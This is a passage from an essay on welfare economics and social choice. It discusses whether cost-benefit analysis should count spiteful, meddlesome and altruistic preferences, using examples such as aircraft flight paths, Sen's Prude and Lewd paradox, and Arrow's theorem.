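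| Meddlesome | Others to make different private choices | Paying to stop a neighbour reading a book |
| Altruistic | Others to be better off | Paying towards a stranger's soundproofing |

The classes overlap. Malicious and altruistic preferences are both about what other people get, so excluding all external preferences means excluding altruistic ones too.

### Spite

*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) describes Amartya Sen's comparison of two societies. In one, the government has taxed a rich person to help a poor one. In the other, it has let the poor person torture the rich one, and the poor person enjoys it. Each person has the same utility in both societies, so anyone who judges societies only by how much utility each person has must consider them equally good.

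The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare replied that such cases are unrealistic, because no real sadist wants his pleasure enough to outweigh his victim's suffering. Chang answers that the desire need not be intense if enough people share it. Suppose a household would need £5,000 to put up with a siren in its garden every night, and 6,000 strangers would each pay £1 to know that it was there. The strangers' combined £6,000 exceeds the household's £5,000, so the siren passes a cost-benefit test. Counting malice at a tenth of its value would not solve the problem, since it would only raise the number of strangers needed from just over 5,000 to just over 50,000. Chang concludes that malice should have no weight.

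Harsanyi thought so too, although he was a utilitarian. In his essay on rational behaviour in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he excludes preferences that arise from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that our obligation to help others get what they want comes from goodwill towards them. Goodwill towards a neighbour gives me a reason to help him sleep, but it can't oblige me to help him hurt somebody else. Harsanyi writes that a spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

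Another utilitarian, J. J. C. Smart, disagreed. He thought sadistic pleasure is bad only because of the harm sadists do. He imagined a universe whose only inhabitant wrongly believes that others are in torment and is delighted, and he saw nothing wrong with the delight. Goodwill towards this man might well include being glad that he is happy, so Harsanyi's argument is weaker when malice has no victim. It is much stronger in the flight path case, where the household gets its £250 of pleasure only if other people actually lie awake.

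### The swimming pool and the theatre

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a far wider exclusion in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He would count personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, but not external preferences, which are about what others should get. In his example, a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students may support the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one.

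Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. Suppose a town can afford a swimming pool or a theatre. Forty residents want to swim and 50 want to see plays. Another 20 never swim but support the pool because they admire athletes, so the pool wins by 60 votes to 50. He objected that each swimmer benefits from somebody else's preference as well as his own.

H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979, in an essay that Nino (1992) reprints in *Rights*, that nobody in the town has voted twice. Double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. If the town ignored the 20 admirers of athletes, Hart argued, it would be "undercounting" them, which is presumably just as bad. He added that the support of heterosexuals with nothing to gain may well have been decisive when England reformed its law on homosexuality in 1967. It is hard to see how the losing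 side could have complained that the procedure treated them unfairly.

Hart accepted that hostile preferences can lead to terrible decisions, but he thought the fault lies in their contempt for people or their denial of liberty, not in the fact that they concern others. Even a hostile majority need not think the minority inferior, and it may prevail only because it is larger.

Dworkin later explained that the phrase about double counting was "meant to summarize the argument, not to make it". His fuller argument concerned a Nazi who wants Jews to have less because they are Jews. An official who gives everyone's preferences equal weight must believe the Nazi's political theory is false. Dworkin held that she can't then treat his wish to see it carried out as one more taste to satisfy. As Chang points out, this argument would also rule out wishes based on any rival theory of justice, including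 egalitarian ones such as John Rawls's. It is also not strictly contradictory to think a view false and still give its supporters some weight. But the official would, oddly, have to find out how popular a view is when she already believes it is wrong.

Dworkin's worry seems better than his arguments for it. If sympathy counts, people with many admirers get more than people with few. Residents across the city might be fond of the richer district's old streets and pay a little to protect them. That district would then get the quiet even if noise disturbed both districts equally. Harsanyi originally counted people's partiality towards their families and friends, but later accepted Dworkin's exclusion of all external preferences.

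### Other people's private choices

Meddlesome preferences are about matters that seem to be someone else's business. Sen and Williams give the example of Mr A, who does not want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. They argue that the stronger desire need not be the more important one, because A has a right to decide what he reads but not what B reads. Sen had already used cases like this to show that private rights can conflict with the Pareto principle.

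In the same volume, the economist James Mirrlees suggests ignoring A's distress on the ground that A "could just decide not to be unhappy" about what B reads. Some people can't decide that, and if they could, B might equally decide not to mind losing the book.

It is also difficult to say which choices are private. Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, notes that almost everything we do affects somebody, so hardly any choices would be private if "private" meant affecting nobody else. John Stuart Mill defined the private sphere by the interests that people ought to have a right to protect, but then we can't use privacy to justify those rights without arguing in a circle. The book is an easy case, but a weekly garden party is harder because the neighbours can hear it.

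### Filtering what goes in

Goodin describes two ways a government can deal with objectionable preferences. An output filter rules out certain decisions however the preferences add up, which is how most rights work. For example, a ban on flights over homes between midnight and five would protect the poorer district without anyone having to ask why the richer one wanted the aircraft moved. An input filter removes a preference before the analyst adds preferences up, as when she cuts the £600 to £350.

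He argues that output filters aren't enough, because a government disrespects people as soon as it gives official weight to a wish to degrade them. In the flight-path case, the aircraft move whether or not the £250 is counted. But residents of the poorer district would have good reason to object to a published appraisal that listed their lost sleep as a benefit to somebody else.

Governments tend to use rights to protect people because they do not want to act on nasty preferences. In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (1995) thinks they turn to rights too soon. People's other preferences, he argues, often give officials a reason to ignore the nasty ones without imposing values of their own. A resident might be ashamed of her spite and wish she did not feel it, so ignoring it would respect what she wants. Or people might agree to give up their say over what others read in return for being left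 alone themselves.

These reasons do not apply to everyone. Some people are happy to be spiteful, and Goodin accepts that a secure majority may never need a small minority's forbearance in return. He argues that the unrepentant sadist enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognises that a man has greater dignity. The sadist's pleasure therefore depends on a public respect for his victims that he would like the government to abandon. This may be true of people who enjoy humiliating others, but the household in the richer district can enjoy the thought of its neighbours lying awake without holding any view about their dignity.

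For such people, Goodin falls back on the rationale for adding up preferences in the first place, and quotes Harsanyi on human sympathy. That gives a utilitarian official a reason to ignore the £250, but the reason no longer comes from the household's own values.

People also filter their own preferences when they have to defend them in public. Goodin cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers often said they would vote one way on public works, then voted another way after a meeting. Community values had become more important to them during the discussion. Few residents would ask at a meeting for the aircraft to move so that other people would sleep badly. Cost-benefit analysis mostly lacks this check, because surveys question people separately and house prices involve no discussion.

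### How kindness can mislead the sum

It may seem perverse to exclude kindness, but it can produce strange results in a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a project would give Ann a benefit worth £10 to her and would cost her £12. Ben cares about Ann and values any net gain or loss of hers at half its size. Ann loses £2, which is as bad for Ben as losing £1, so the sum is −£3. Now suppose that a survey asks Ben how much he would pay for Ann to have the benefit and does not mention her costs. He answers £5. The analyst calculates

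£10 + £5 − £12 = +£3

and recommends a project that leaves both of them worse off.

The economist Paul Milgrom argued in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993) that cost-benefit analysis should leave out altruistic values. Suppose a project would give Ann a benefit worth £10 but cost her £12, and Ben values her gains and losses at half their amount. If an analyst counts Ben's concern for Ann's benefit but not for her costs, the project shows a net gain of £3, even though it makes Ann worse off. The analyst could avoid this mistake by counting his concern for her costs as well, but the total would then be 1.5 × (£10 − £12), or −£3. Without Ben's concern it would be −£2. Including his concern makes the loss larger but doesn't change the sign, so the analyst might as well leave it out.

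Ben's £5 seems to matter more if a third person, Carl, bears the £12 cost. Ann and Ben together would appear to value the project at £15, which is enough to compensate him. In fact they would never raise £12. Ann's net gain shrinks with every pound she contributes, and so does Ben's reason to help. If she pays t pounds, Ben will pay at most half of what she has left from her £10 gain, and their total is

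t + ½(10 − t) = 5 + ½t.

Ann will not pay more than £10, so the total can't exceed £10. The project fails the potential compensation test, just as it would if Ben did not care about Ann.

The result is different if Ben cares about Ann's benefit but not about her money. Suppose again that Ann pays the £12, and that the benefit is quiet, which Ben wants her to have. The project is then worth £5 to him, even though she thinks it isn't worth what she pays. He could pay her £3 to accept it and both would be better off, so the sum of +£3 is correct. But Ben puts more value on Ann's quiet than she does, which is close to meddling. If he respected her priorities, his concern would not affect the result.

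In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, Yew-Kwang Ng objects to counting concern for others even when it is counted consistently. His example uses units of welfare that he assumes are comparable between people. Person 1 cares only about his own welfare, while Person 2 cares about her own and half as much about Person 1's.

| | Person 1's welfare | Person 2's welfare | Total welfare | Total including person 2's concern |
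|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Option Y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

If X is changed to Y, person 2 loses five units of welfare and person 1 gains four. Her concern for his gain does not make her any happier, but in her preferences it offsets two of the five units she loses. With this concern included, the sum of their preferences favours Y, although she still prefers X and total welfare is higher there. This happens because person 1's welfare is counted one and a half times, once in his own preferences and half as much again in hers.

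Ng would still count feelings. He imagines drawing lots to decide which of two people must die, where one has no close friends and the other has a family who would grieve. He thinks most of us would hope that the second survives, because the family's suffering is real and has not already been counted. He excludes concern that does not affect how a person feels. To show that such concern exists, he describes a choice between two futures, which you will forget having made. In the first, you are blissfully happy and everyone else is in hell. In the second, you are very slightly less happy and everyone else is content. Most people would pick the second, although they would be happier in the first.

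On this view, the spiteful household's £250 stays in the sum if the household really enjoys its neighbours' lost sleep. Ng allows that a government might ignore such feelings because counting them has side effects, but Harsanyi would ignore them on principle.

### Wilderness that nobody visits

Existence value is what people would pay for something to exist even if they will never see or use it. The economist John Krutilla drew attention to it in 1967. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Richard Carson and colleagues surveyed American households for the state government and found that the median household would pay about $31 to prevent a similar spill. That came to $2.8 billion across the country, mostly from people who had presumably never visited the area.

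Some of this money may reflect altruism, for example if a household wants its grandchildren to see the coast. The argument about Ann and Ben applies to that part, since the grandchildren may also inherit some of the costs. But someone might pay just because she thinks the coast should stay as it is. Dworkin's definition does not seem to cover her preference, because it is not about what anyone else gets. Ng would not count it unless the coast's fate affected how she felt. He could count the welfare of the sea otters directly, but on his view a remote canyon with no animals or visitors would be worth nothing.

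The economist Michael Hanemann defended counting such values on the grounds that economists rarely ask about motives. He noted that before the Second Vatican Council relaxed the rules on abstaining from meat, nobody estimating the demand for fish proposed leaving out Catholics who ate it from a sense of duty. His point is fair for fish, since a Catholic buying it is choosing their own dinner, but someone paying to preserve a coast is helping to decide what happens to land that many others have views about.

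Dan Acland, another economist, proposes counting preferences only on matters over which people should be sovereign. The case for willingness to pay depends heavily on consumer sovereignty, so it is sensible to ask how far that sovereignty extends. A household should presumably be sovereign over what it will give up for quiet in its own garden, but not over how well another district sleeps. The analyst can therefore exclude the £250 without establishing whether the motive was malice or something more innocent.

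The coast is harder to classify. Even if every citizen should have a say in its future, that say need not depend on how much she would pay. If the public should decide together, a vote or a law protecting the coast may be more suitable than a larger figure in the cost-benefit analysis.

### A father, a congregation and an angry tenant

Suppose £80 of a poorer household's £200 reflects a father's concern that the noise would wake his young daughter. His preference is about someone else, so Dworkin's rule appears to exclude it. Ng's argument would also exclude it, except for any distress her bad nights caused him. But both arguments assume that the sum already includes the daughter's own interest in sleeping. No one surveys small children, and she has no money to pay with. If her sleep counts only through her father's £80, removing that amount would leave her interest out of the sum altogether,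 not correct any double counting.

Religious preferences are easier to divide. A congregation under the new flight path may want to hear its Sunday service, while one of its members would also pay to stop other people from flying on Sundays. Chang would count the first preference and exclude the second, because he thinks we should respect people's moral and religious views about how to live their own lives but not their wish to impose those views on others.

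Dworkin was stricter and would have excluded even the preference of someone who chooses to consume less so that others can have more. Chang objects that this rule would give a government a reason to make such people consume more and to discourage environmentalists from recycling, as though their principles were a fault in the market.

The flight path example gives a similar result. The householder in the richer district offers nothing because she thinks the move unfair, so the sum for her and a poorer household is −£200. Excluding her moral view raises her figure to £900 and the sum to +£700, so the authority would move the aircraft for her benefit after she had refused it. Chang's rule would probably leave her figure at zero, since she is deciding what she herself will accept.

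A tenant in the poorer district might ask for £260 instead of £200 because she thinks it unjust to send noise to people who have less. Harsanyi's list of antisocial preferences includes resentment, but this tenant bears nobody ill will. Dworkin would exclude the extra £60 as a political preference. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell would include it because they treat a taste for fairness like any other taste.

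Dworkin seems right here. The tenant is making a claim about what the authority ought to do, and £60 is a poor measure of whether the claim is true. A richer tenant with the same opinion might have asked for £300 more. The authority should consider her argument and answer it. If it leaves out the £60 without considering her argument, she has no say in the decision.

### Who decides what counts?

An analyst will rarely know how much of a household's £600 comes from spite. People are unlikely to admit it in a survey, and the price of a house does not show why the buyer wanted quiet. Dworkin thought voting has the same problem, which was one of his reasons for protecting people with rights instead of trying to remove external preferences from the count.

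Goodin would leave the filtering to policymakers, who answer to voters afterwards. He also suggests that legislatures forbid members to insult groups of citizens in debate, as they already forbid insults between members. He concedes that such a rule would be little more than a polite fiction, because members could still vote as their constituents wished.

Anyone deciding which preferences to exclude will need a moral view. Harsanyi's rule depends on goodwill, Dworkin's on equality, and Acland's on what people should be sovereign over. Harsanyi mentions that the philosopher Leonard Nelson tried to separate legitimate interests from illegitimate ones, but regrets that Nelson offered no clear formal criterion. The legal scholar Edwin Baker suggested excluding only preferences that deny people's equal worth. Larry Alexander, another legal scholar, pointed out that someone can believe women should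 not do certain jobs and still sincerely think women and men have equal moral worth. Baker's rule would apparently count that person's preference in full.

Counting every preference also relies on a moral view, because it treats one household's pleasure in another's lost sleep as a reason to move the aircraft. An analyst who does not want to make that judgment alone can report both sums, as British officials already do with distributional weights. Here both are positive, +£400 with the spite and +£150 without it, so the minister can approve the move without deciding whether spite should count. If the total were still +£400 but spite contributed £450 to it, the sum without spite would be −£50, and she would have to decide whether to count it.

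## When excluding preferences overrides unanimous agreement

Leaving spite out of the flight-path sum ignores something the richer household wants, but excluding a preference can also mean ignoring something everybody wants. Suppose Ann and Ben both drink, and each disapproves of the other's drinking. Each would need £1 a day to accept a ban on their own drinking, and would pay £2 a day for a ban on the other's.

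| Policy | Ann, all preferences | Ben, all preferences | Sum of self-regarding preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban for Ann only | −£1 | +£2 | −£1 |
| Ban for Ben only | +£2 | −£1 | −£1 |
| Ban for both | +£1 | +£1 | −£2 |

Both people would rather have a ban that applies to both than no ban, so the Pareto principle favours the ban. But if the analyst excludes preferences about other people's lives, the ban counts only as a £1 loss to each person. Its total is then −£2, so it ranks last.

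Much depends on why Ann minds. If Ben sings when he is drunk and wakes her up, her £2 is about her own sleep and the analyst should not have excluded it. The hard case is when Ben drinks quietly at home and Ann's evening is the same either way, but she thinks he shouldn't do it.

### One book and two readers

This example involves adding up money, but Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that the same conflict arises with rankings alone. His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, usually called Prude and Lewd.

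| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude thinks the book is indecent, and would rather suffer through it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like even more for Prude to have to. A society that respects both private choices and unanimous preferences would rank the options as follows:

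1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business. He prefers nobody, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude".
2. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
3. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".

Put together, "Prude" ranks above "Lewd", "Lewd" above "nobody", and "nobody" above "Prude". Whichever option society chooses, it ranks another one higher.

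Sen proved that no rule for ranking options can avoid such circles if it works for every possible set of individual rankings, satisfies the Pareto principle, and lets at least two people each settle the social ranking of at least one pair of options. The last condition is a very weak form of liberty. It would be met if each person could decide only whether to sleep on their back or their side.

### Meddling, contracts and self-restraint

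Julian Blau argued in 1975 that the paradox comes from meddling, which he defined as opposing somebody else's private choice more strongly than one cares about one's own. Rankings alone can sometimes show this. Prude ranks "nobody" first, "Prude" second and "Lewd" third, so the gap between "nobody" and "Lewd" must be bigger for him than the gap between "nobody" and "Prude". He therefore minds Lewd's reading more than his own. The same reasoning shows that Lewd is meddlesome too.

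With two people, the circle can arise only if both are meddlesome. If Prude cared more about avoiding the book than about keeping it from Lewd, he would rather Lewd read it than read it himself, and the two men would no longer agree on anything.

One repair is to suspend both people's rights when both have meddlesome preferences. The Pareto principle then rules out Lewd reading the book, but the two men disagree about whether Prude should read it or nobody should, so society needs another way to choose between those outcomes. A bigger problem is that people lose control of their own private lives because of their preferences about other people's, even if they have never acted on them. Another repair is to assume that nobody is meddlesome, but then the rule doesn't cover a society with two meddlesome people.

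That second repair is even less attractive if freedom means more than getting your way. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person is unfree if others could interfere with her at will, whether or not they do. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, Christian List argues that a version of Sen's paradox arises for this kind of freedom too, and doubts that restricting people's preferences can easily avoid it. His doubt seems right, because if Lewd can read only as long as his neighbours don't mind, he depends on their goodwill.

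Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will use his own right and read it, which is Prude's worst outcome. So Prude does better to give up his right and read the book himself. This removes the circle, and both men prefer the result to what they would have got by exercising their rights. Chang defends a similar solution, arguing that familiar liberal principles already allow people to give up rights.

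The problem with the bargain is that someone has to enforce it. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, adds that Prude would read the book only on condition that Lewd did not. Once they have agreed, Prude would rather not read it and Lewd would rather borrow it. Ann and Ben have the same problem. If they both promise to stop drinking, each is £1 a day better off, but Ann could gain another £1 by drinking in secret. Sen later objected that policing such contracts would itself threaten liberty, since somebody would have to check that Prude was really reading.

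Prude waiving a right also differs from an official thinking he would waive it. Prude consents if he signs a contract, but he has not consented if the official works out from his ranking that he would have signed and hands him the book. Relying on hypothetical consent has the same weakness as the potential compensation test, which relies on a hypothetical payment.

Sen's own proposal, published in 1976, instead changes the Pareto principle so that one option is socially better than another if everyone prefers it and also wants that preference to count. Lewd might enjoy the thought of Prude struggling through the book but believe that what Prude reads is none of his business. He would then not want his preference for "Prude" over "Lewd" to count. The unanimous preference would no longer make "Prude" socially better, and Lewd would read the book. Sen showed that one person who respects everybody's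 rights in this way is enough to prevent the paradox.

If nobody is willing to hold back, the paradox returns. And self-restraint can be expensive in a cost-benefit analysis, where there are no rights to protect the person who shows it. If Ann withdraws her £2 and Ben keeps his, the sums become

- ban for Ann only: −£1 + £2 = +£1
- ban for Ben only: £0 − £1 = −£1
- ban for both: −£1 + £1 = £0.

The analyst would recommend a ban for Ann only. She would lose her own freedom because she respected Ben's, so an analyst using Sen's proposal would also need to protect private choices.

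### Deferring to people about their own lives

Sen gave each person control over a single pair of options. A much stronger rule would defer to each person whenever she is the only one affected. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, works out what a society must be like if it follows that rule. He describes a social outcome as a list of what happens to each person, and allows lotteries over outcomes. His theorem has four assumptions:

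1. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
2. Society does too.
3. No person cares how her own outcome is correlated with other people's, although she may care a great deal about theirs.
4. If two lotteries differ only in one person's prospects, society ranks them as she does. Mori calls this individual sovereignty.

It follows from these that

society's utility = (w₁ × u₁) + (w₂ × u₂) + …

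where u₁ is the first person's utility from her own outcome alone, and w₁ is a positive weight. Other-regarding preferences drop out completely, except that society may use them to choose the weights.

The result depends heavily on the third assumption. In one lottery, a coin decides whether Ann and Ben both drink or both abstain. In another, it decides which one of them drinks. Each has a 50% chance of drinking in either lottery, so by the third assumption Ann doesn't care which one she faces. Ben's prospects are the same in both, so society must defer to Ann and be indifferent too. If society never cares how one person's outcome is correlated with the others', its utility must be a sum of separate parts, one for each person. Because society defers to each person about her own prospects, her part must rank them as she does, so it is her self-regarding utility multiplied by a positive number.

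No choice of weights can justify the drinking ban, because each person's self-regarding change is negative and so the weighted sum is too. Mori accepts this and gives up the Pareto principle. He also recognises that someone who thinks other-regarding preferences should do more than set the weights can treat the theorem as an argument against such a strong form of sovereignty.

Sovereignty is a strong rule. A law requiring a car passenger to wear a seat belt breaks it if she would rather take the risk, even if she and the government both want her to avoid serious injury.

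The assumption about correlation also excludes some ordinary preferences. Ann might accept a ban that applied to everybody but resent one that applied only to her. Mori mentions pupils whose view of a school depends on who else goes there. Gibbard found in 1974 that preferences of this kind can produce a cycle even without the Pareto principle. Suppose Ann wants her front door to match Ben's, while Ben wants his to be different from hers. If both doors are red, Ben would rather his were blue. Ann would then want hers blue too, Ben would want his red again, and Ann would follow, leaving both doors red as before. Each change affects one door, so a society that always deferred to the door's owner would never settle on a pair of colours.

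Sovereignty never applies to a flight path that must cross either the richer district or the poorer one, because no two routes differ for only one household. Mori extends the theorem to cases where some outcomes are impossible, and finds that the strength of sovereignty depends on which outcomes remain possible. When few remain, people's preferences may not even reveal what they want for themselves. A household might prefer that the aircraft fly over the other district because it wants quiet, or it might not mind noise and simply dislike the people who live there. If the authority could also soundproof one house at a time, the household's preferences about soundproofing would help to distinguish these motives.

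### When small concerns add up

The opposite approach is to keep the Pareto principle. Eden and Piacquadio (2025) show in *The Ethical Mirror* that this leaves little room for private preferences in a large society, because a social ranking that satisfies the principle must closely match people's ethical views. In their model, as Mori describes it, each person's utility is the sum of a self-regarding part, which depends on her own consumption, and an other-regarding part, which depends on everyone's. The other-regarding parts then almost entirely determine any social welfare function that increases with each person's utility.

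This is surprising, since most people care far more about themselves than about any stranger. But there are a lot of strangers. In a town of 10,001 people, let each resident value their own drinking at £10 a year and be willing to pay a penny a year for each other resident to stop. A total ban costs each resident £10 and gives them

10,000 × £0.01 = £100

in return. Everyone is £90 better off by their own reckoning, so any rule that respects unanimity must prefer the ban to no ban. Their self-regarding losses, which come to £100,010, make no difference to this. Nor do distributional weights, because nobody loses.

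In any town where each person has more than 1,000 fellow residents, a penny for each of them outweighs the £10. This assumes that concern adds up across strangers, which it may not. If each resident would pay at most £5 in total, however many others stopped drinking, nobody would want the ban.

Eden and Piacquadio see a new rationale for paternalism here. If people are paternalistic about each other's choices, a social ranking that satisfies the Pareto principle must be paternalistic too. Similarly, if people dislike income inequality among strangers, that tightly limits how much inequality the social ranking can allow. An economist choosing distributional weights might welcome this, because the weights would then partly reflect the public's moral views.

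The economists Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness, quoted in *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), also want welfare economics to recognise such preferences. Experiments have found that many people are altruistic or dislike inequality, and Fehr and Charness think it makes little sense to calculate the best policies as if everyone cared only about their own consumption. This is a fair objection to descriptions of what people want that leave these preferences out. It is less clear that a government should act on everything people want, since some people want more inequality, and a rule that follows people's ethical views will also follow the bad ones.

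Mori describes the two results as complementary. In Eden and Piacquadio's model, a social welfare function that satisfies the Pareto principle largely ignores self-regarding preferences, while in Mori's model, one that defers to people about their own lives largely ignores other-regarding preferences.

### Can fairness make everyone worse off?

Kaplow and Shavell turned this kind of conflict into a general argument against fairness. A rule is welfarist if it ranks outcomes only by how much utility each person has. A rule that excludes some preferences is not welfarist, because it also considers where the utility comes from. Kaplow and Shavell claim that any non-welfarist rule must sometimes prefer an outcome that is worse for everybody.

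In their proof, a rule that is not welfarist must rank some outcome A above another outcome B even though each person has the same utility in both. If everyone in B then gets a little more money, everyone prefers B to A. But if the rule is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in an outcome can't cause a jump in its ranking, and the amount of money is small enough, the rule still ranks A above B.

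To put numbers on this, suppose a richer household would pay at most £200 to be rid of the aircraft, and a poorer household would accept exactly £200 to have them. If the richer one pays the poorer one £200, both are as well off as before. But the airport authority thinks it is unfair to buy quiet from poorer people, and counts this as a cost of £50. Then the airline finds that the new route saves fuel, and offers each household £10. Both households now want the move. The authority calculates

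£10 + £10 − £50 = −£30

and refuses.

Chang replies that a theory of fairness can have several principles and give the Pareto principle priority over the rest. Fairness would then matter only when people's preferences conflict, and would help decide whose should prevail. In this example, the authority would approve the move because the poorer household wants it and nobody is asking for protection. If the poorer household objected, the authority could take the unfairness into account.

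The proof doesn't apply to a rule like this because the rule isn't continuous. If the airline pays nothing, the authority refuses the move because of an unfairness it values at £50, but if the airline pays each household a penny, the authority approves. That would be strange if the unfairness were bad in itself, like pollution. It is more reasonable if fairness is a claim that belongs to the poorer household, which can choose to give it up for a penny.

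Giving unanimity priority can produce a cycle, though. A rule might follow Ann and Ben's preferences where they agree and use the self-regarding sum where they don't. They agree that a ban for both is better than no ban. They disagree about whether no ban is better than a ban for Ann only, so the rule ranks no ban higher because its sum is higher (0 against −£1). They also disagree about whether a ban for Ann only is better than a ban for both, so the rule ranks a ban for Ann only higher (−£1 against −£2). The rule therefore ranks a ban for both above no ban, no ban above a ban for Ann only, and a ban for Ann only above a ban for both.

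Chang's own examples of fair social welfare functions avoid such circles and rank every pair of options, but give up some conditions that social choice theorists often impose and that he considers too restrictive. He assumes the Pareto principle, without defending it, to show that someone who accepts it can still care about fairness.

Sen went further and concluded that the Pareto principle was unacceptable "as a universal rule", though he granted that there is something very central in the idea that a community can't reject what all its members prefer. He thought the authority of a unanimous preference depends partly on the reasons behind it. Ann and Ben agree on the ban because each cares more about controlling somebody else than about their own freedom, and it is not obvious why a government should give weight to an agreement of that kind.

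Kaplow and Shavell would answer that refusing the ban leaves both people worse off. But this is true only if getting what you prefer is the same as being better off, and it may not be, most clearly when your preference is about something that never affects you. If Ben's sobriety makes no difference to Ann's life, the ban takes away something she enjoys and gives her nothing. Judged by how well their lives go, the ban makes both worse off, and lifting it would be the Pareto improvement. If Ann lies awake upset about Ben's drinking, however, her distress is part of her own life and this reply fails.

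In *Preferences, Self-Regarding and Other-Regarding*, the legal scholar Giovanni Tuzet builds a similar distinction, between internal and external preferences, into the definition of efficiency. He draws on Mill's principle that society may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Hockett (2008), in *Pareto versus Welfare*, objects more generally to letting unrestricted preferences override a standard of welfare. Anyone who constructs a social welfare function must decide whose preferences to include and how to combine them. Most theorists leave out animals, for example. Hockett argues that such decisions rest on standards that apply to people whatever they prefer, just as a speed limit applies to drivers who want to go faster. An analyst can't use a standard to decide who is better off and then switch to unrestricted preferences to decide who is worse off.

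This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that any particular standard is right. The analyst who overrules Ann and Ben still owes them a reason for the standard she used.

### Agreement based on conflicting beliefs

Unanimity can also mislead when people care only about themselves. An airport wants to introduce a new landing system, and nobody knows whether it will shift the aircraft north or south. Ann and Bob live on opposite sides of the runway.

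| | Aircraft shift north | Aircraft shift south |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | +£300 | −£500 |
| Bob | −£500 | +£300 |
| Sum | −£200 | −£200 |

Ann is 90% sure that the aircraft will shift north, so the system is worth

(0.9 × £300) − (0.1 × £500) = +£220

to her. Bob is 90% sure that they will shift south, so it is worth +£220 to him as well. Both want the system, and the sum of what they would pay is +£440. Yet the loser will lose £200 more than the winner gains, whichever way the aircraft go.

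The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. Ann and Bob both want the system only because they disagree about how likely a shift north is. Ann should want it only if the chance is above 62.5%, and Bob only if it is below 37.5%, so no single probability could justify both preferences. If they had the same information and drew the same conclusion from it, at least one of them would stop wanting the system.

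Exclusion would not help here, since neither preference is about anybody else. Correcting beliefs would help, and in this example the analyst doesn't need to know which way the aircraft will go, because the sum is −£200 in both cases. Suppose, however, that Ann would gain £700 rather than £300 from a shift north. The sum would then be +£200 if the aircraft went north and −£200 if they went south, and the answer would depend on whether the chance of north was above 50%. If experts disagreed about that, somebody would have to choose whose estimate to use.

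In 2004, the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto principle only to choices where people agree on the probabilities. Society then has to form its own beliefs about everything else, and under their conditions these are a weighted average of people's probabilities. Mori reaches a similar result by extending his theorem to people with different beliefs. With equal weights, Ann's 90% and Bob's 10% average to 50%. At that probability, each of them has an expected loss of £100 in the original example.

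The airport might still feel uneasy about refusing something that both residents have asked for. If Ann and Bob had bet £50 on which way the aircraft would go, each expecting to win, few people would want to stop them. The airport could likewise let them have the landing system, provided nobody else was affected, but its analyst could not report that the system was worth £440 to them.

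## Whether corrected preferences can be combined by ranking alone

Ann and Bob agreed on the landing system only because their beliefs conflicted. Suppose an analyst has corrected all such beliefs and excluded every preference about other people's lives. She still has to combine the remaining preferences, and the simplest information people can give her is a ranking of the options, without sums of money.

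Ann, Ben and Carl have to divide £100, and there are three proposals. Each of them knows what every proposal pays and cares only about their own share.

| | X | Y | Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | £50 | £60 | £0 | Y, X, Z |
| Ben | £50 | £0 | £20 | X, Z, Y |
| Carl | £0 | £40 | £80 | Z, Y, X |

Ann and Carl prefer Y to X, Ben and Carl prefer Z to Y, and Ann and Ben prefer X to Z. Majority voting therefore ranks the proposals in a circle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such circles in 1785. The analyst has nothing left to correct, because none of the three is mistaken, spiteful or meddlesome.

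If the three vote on two proposals and then put the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result. Z wins if they start with X against Y, X wins if they start with Y against Z, and Y wins if they start with X against Z.

Correcting preferences can even create a circle. Suppose Carl actually prefers Y to Z, because he thinks £80 is too much for one person. Y then beats both other proposals. If the analyst excludes Carl's view about fairness and counts only his interest in the money, the circle returns.

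### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings, but the theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 covers them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists its five conditions:

1. The rule works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
2. It always produces a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
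3. It follows people's preferences where they are unanimous, as the Pareto principle requires.
4. How the rule ranks two options depends on people's preferences between those two, and not on how they rank any others. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
5. Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preference for one option over another always prevails, whatever anyone else prefers.

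Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three options and at least two people. Majority voting fails only the condition that the group's ranking be transitive. Arrow required the rule to work for every possible set of individual rankings because a society may have to choose its rule before it knows what people will want.

### Why the conditions conflict

The conflict is easiest to see with three people and three options. Leaving ties aside, D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, counts more than 10^168 ways to turn their rankings into a social ranking. Independence and the Pareto principle leave only eight candidates.

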